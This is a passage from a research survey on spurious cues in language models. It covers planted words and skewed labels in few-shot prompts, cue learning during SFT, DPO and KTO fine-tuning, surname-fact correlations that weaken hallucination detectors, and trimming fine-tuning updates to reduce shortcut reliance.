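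Marking one example out of eight was enough to mislead the models, and it lowered their scores more than marking four did. Tang and colleagues also report that larger models rely more on planted cues. This is true of the largest OPT model compared with the smallest, but the effect doesn't increase steadily with size. On the same film reviews, the planted word lowered scores by 5.8 points for OPT-1.3B, 0.8 for OPT-2.7B and 20.6 for OPT-13B.

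Newer models can still depend heavily on the examples in their prompts, although the most recent evidence concerns the examples' labels rather than the words in their text. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models, which have had no instruction training, eight labeled examples of classifying animal descriptions as "cat" or "dog". When all eight examples were labeled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B scored 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight.

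The models could still recognise a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favoured the correct answer almost every time, but later layers overrode it, much as later layers worked against negation in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Putting the examples in the chat format used to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reduced its accuracy gap to 18 points, though the benefit varied between model families. Because the labels alone have such a large effect, a test of a planted word has to keep the labels in the prompt balanced.

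Examples in the prompt often help despite these risks. Madaan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models with up to 405 billion parameters on NLI. Most scores were poor without examples and much better with just one. They also examined 40 of the largest model's errors on MultiNLI, and in every case people could reasonably have disagreed about the label. This suggests obvious cue-driven mistakes were uncommon on ordinary test items, but they didn't compare items where a word helps with items where it misleads.

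### Fine-tuning on planted cues

Large models still learn cues when they are fine-tuned, which is the setup closest to the classic experiments. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on text with planted cues. They were more robust than smaller models, but all three still did better when a cue pointed to the right label than when it pointed to the wrong one. Llama 2 13B was sometimes less robust than Llama 2 7B.

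During fine-tuning, chatbots learn mostly from answers rather than labels. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses individual answers marked as good or bad. In DPO and KTO, a word that is more common in good answers than in bad ones could become a cue for a good answer.

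In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested all three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They planted each cue in either 10% or 90% of the training data. The table shows how average accuracy changed when that share rose from 10% to 90%.

| Task and cue in good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
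|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, particular words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Questions about a document, particular words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions about a document, a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a document, always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

The word cues barely affected accuracy, but that doesn't show that they had no effect on the models. In maths, the words were "the", "number" and "in", which can appear in a solution without making it wrong. Counting how often they appeared in the models' answers would be a better test. SFT also uses only the good answers, so the model gets no contrast between good answers with the word and bad ones without it. The large drop came from training a model to reply "no answer" to nearly everything, which isn't a word cue.

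Ravuru and Srivastava found natural cues in RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for reward models (models that score answers), but they didn't test whether models trained on such data use these cues. Proebsting and Poliak also found strong cues in NLI datasets written by language models.

### Surnames and confident errors

Words can also become cues to facts. In Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, the words were surnames and the "labels" were facts such as a person's birth city. They invented 20,000 people and linked each surname to particular facts with a strength of ρ. With probability ρ, a person got the fact that went with the surname, and otherwise a random one. If there are K possible values, the share of people with the usual one is:

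ρ + (1 − ρ) / K

With ρ at 0.9 and 100 possible cities, about 90% of people with a given surname would come from the same city.

They trained GPT-2-like models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on short biographies of some of these people, then taught them to say "I don't know" about the others. As ρ rose, the models refused less often when asked about unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones. Larger models did no better. Methods for detecting made-up answers, most of which rely on signs of uncertainty, also got worse, both in these models and in SmolLM2-1.7B after further training on the biographies.

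It makes sense that these detectors fail, because a guess based on a strong correlation needn't look uncertain. If ρ is 0.9, guessing an unknown person's city from their surname would be right about nine times out of ten. High confidence in that guess could be justified even though no text the model has processed about that person supports it.

For real facts, the researchers measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B were more confident and more consistent when the names appeared together more often. For the two smaller models, most detectors did barely better than guessing in the group where the names appeared together most often. These results fit the planted experiment, but they are weaker evidence of a spurious cue, because names that often appear together also tend to be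 related. The tests concern factual recall, so they don't show that GPT-5 relies on words like "nobody" in NLI.

### Trimming the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, try to remove cues after fine-tuning. They take the change that fine-tuning made to each matrix of weights and split it into components:

fine-tuned weights − original weights = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

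Each component responds to one direction in its input (v) and adds to one direction in its output (u), with a strength of σ. They keep the components with the highest σ and discard the rest, without retraining. If a matrix has 1,000 components and they keep 10%, 100 remain.

They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 3 1B on four datasets with natural cues. In MultiNLI, QQP and FEVER, the cue was the overlap between two texts. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the cue was the mention of certain groups. This was the only cue that involved particular words.

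In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, trimming reduced the accuracy gap between examples where the cue helps and examples where it misleads. The reduction ranged from 23% to 68%, with the largest for the smallest model on CivilComments, and accuracy fell by less than two points. The abstract gives a reduction of up to five times, but a 68% reduction shrinks the gap only about threefold.

Sun and Troitskii propose that cues end up mainly in the weaker components. Trimming may instead partly undo the fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that both explanations could contribute to their results. The second explanation clearly applies to their test in which they planted a marker in every negative film review and in no positive ones. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 51% on reviews where the marker did not predict the label, compared with 88% for the original model. Keeping 5% of the components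 brought accuracy back to 87%, so the model would have been better off without the fine-tuning.

Trimming needs no labels for the cue. But the best number of components was found by measuring the accuracy gap on examples grouped by the cue, so someone who doesn't know the cue would have to choose that number another way.

### Missing tests of current models

There is little evidence on the strongest current models in any setting. Only the test of factual recall includes GPT-5, the newest large model in these studies. The planted-word results for prompts with examples come from GPT-2 and OPT, and the fine-tuning experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Scores from older models don't show whether newer ones still make the same mistakes, or make them less often but on the same examples.

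Reasoning models are a particular gap in the research, since working through a problem could either correct a first guess or justify it. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), which studied links between sentence patterns and subject areas, did not test them. It also calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because outsiders can't confirm that those models trained on the data containing the links. Research on words has the same problem. If a company doesn't publish its training data, outsiders can't count how often a word appears with a label in it, so they can only test the model's answers.

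*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced SNLI's premises with uninformative ones and compared accuracy on easy and hard hypotheses. A model that ignores cues in the hypothesis should do about equally well on both, but RoBERTa's accuracy differed by 23.3 points. A system that judged hypotheses against generated images showed no strong bias, although it tended to label hypotheses about intentions, such as "trying to escape", as neutral. Researchers could reuse these examples to check whether words like "sleeping" still lead a current language model to answer "contradiction", with and without step-by-step reasoning.
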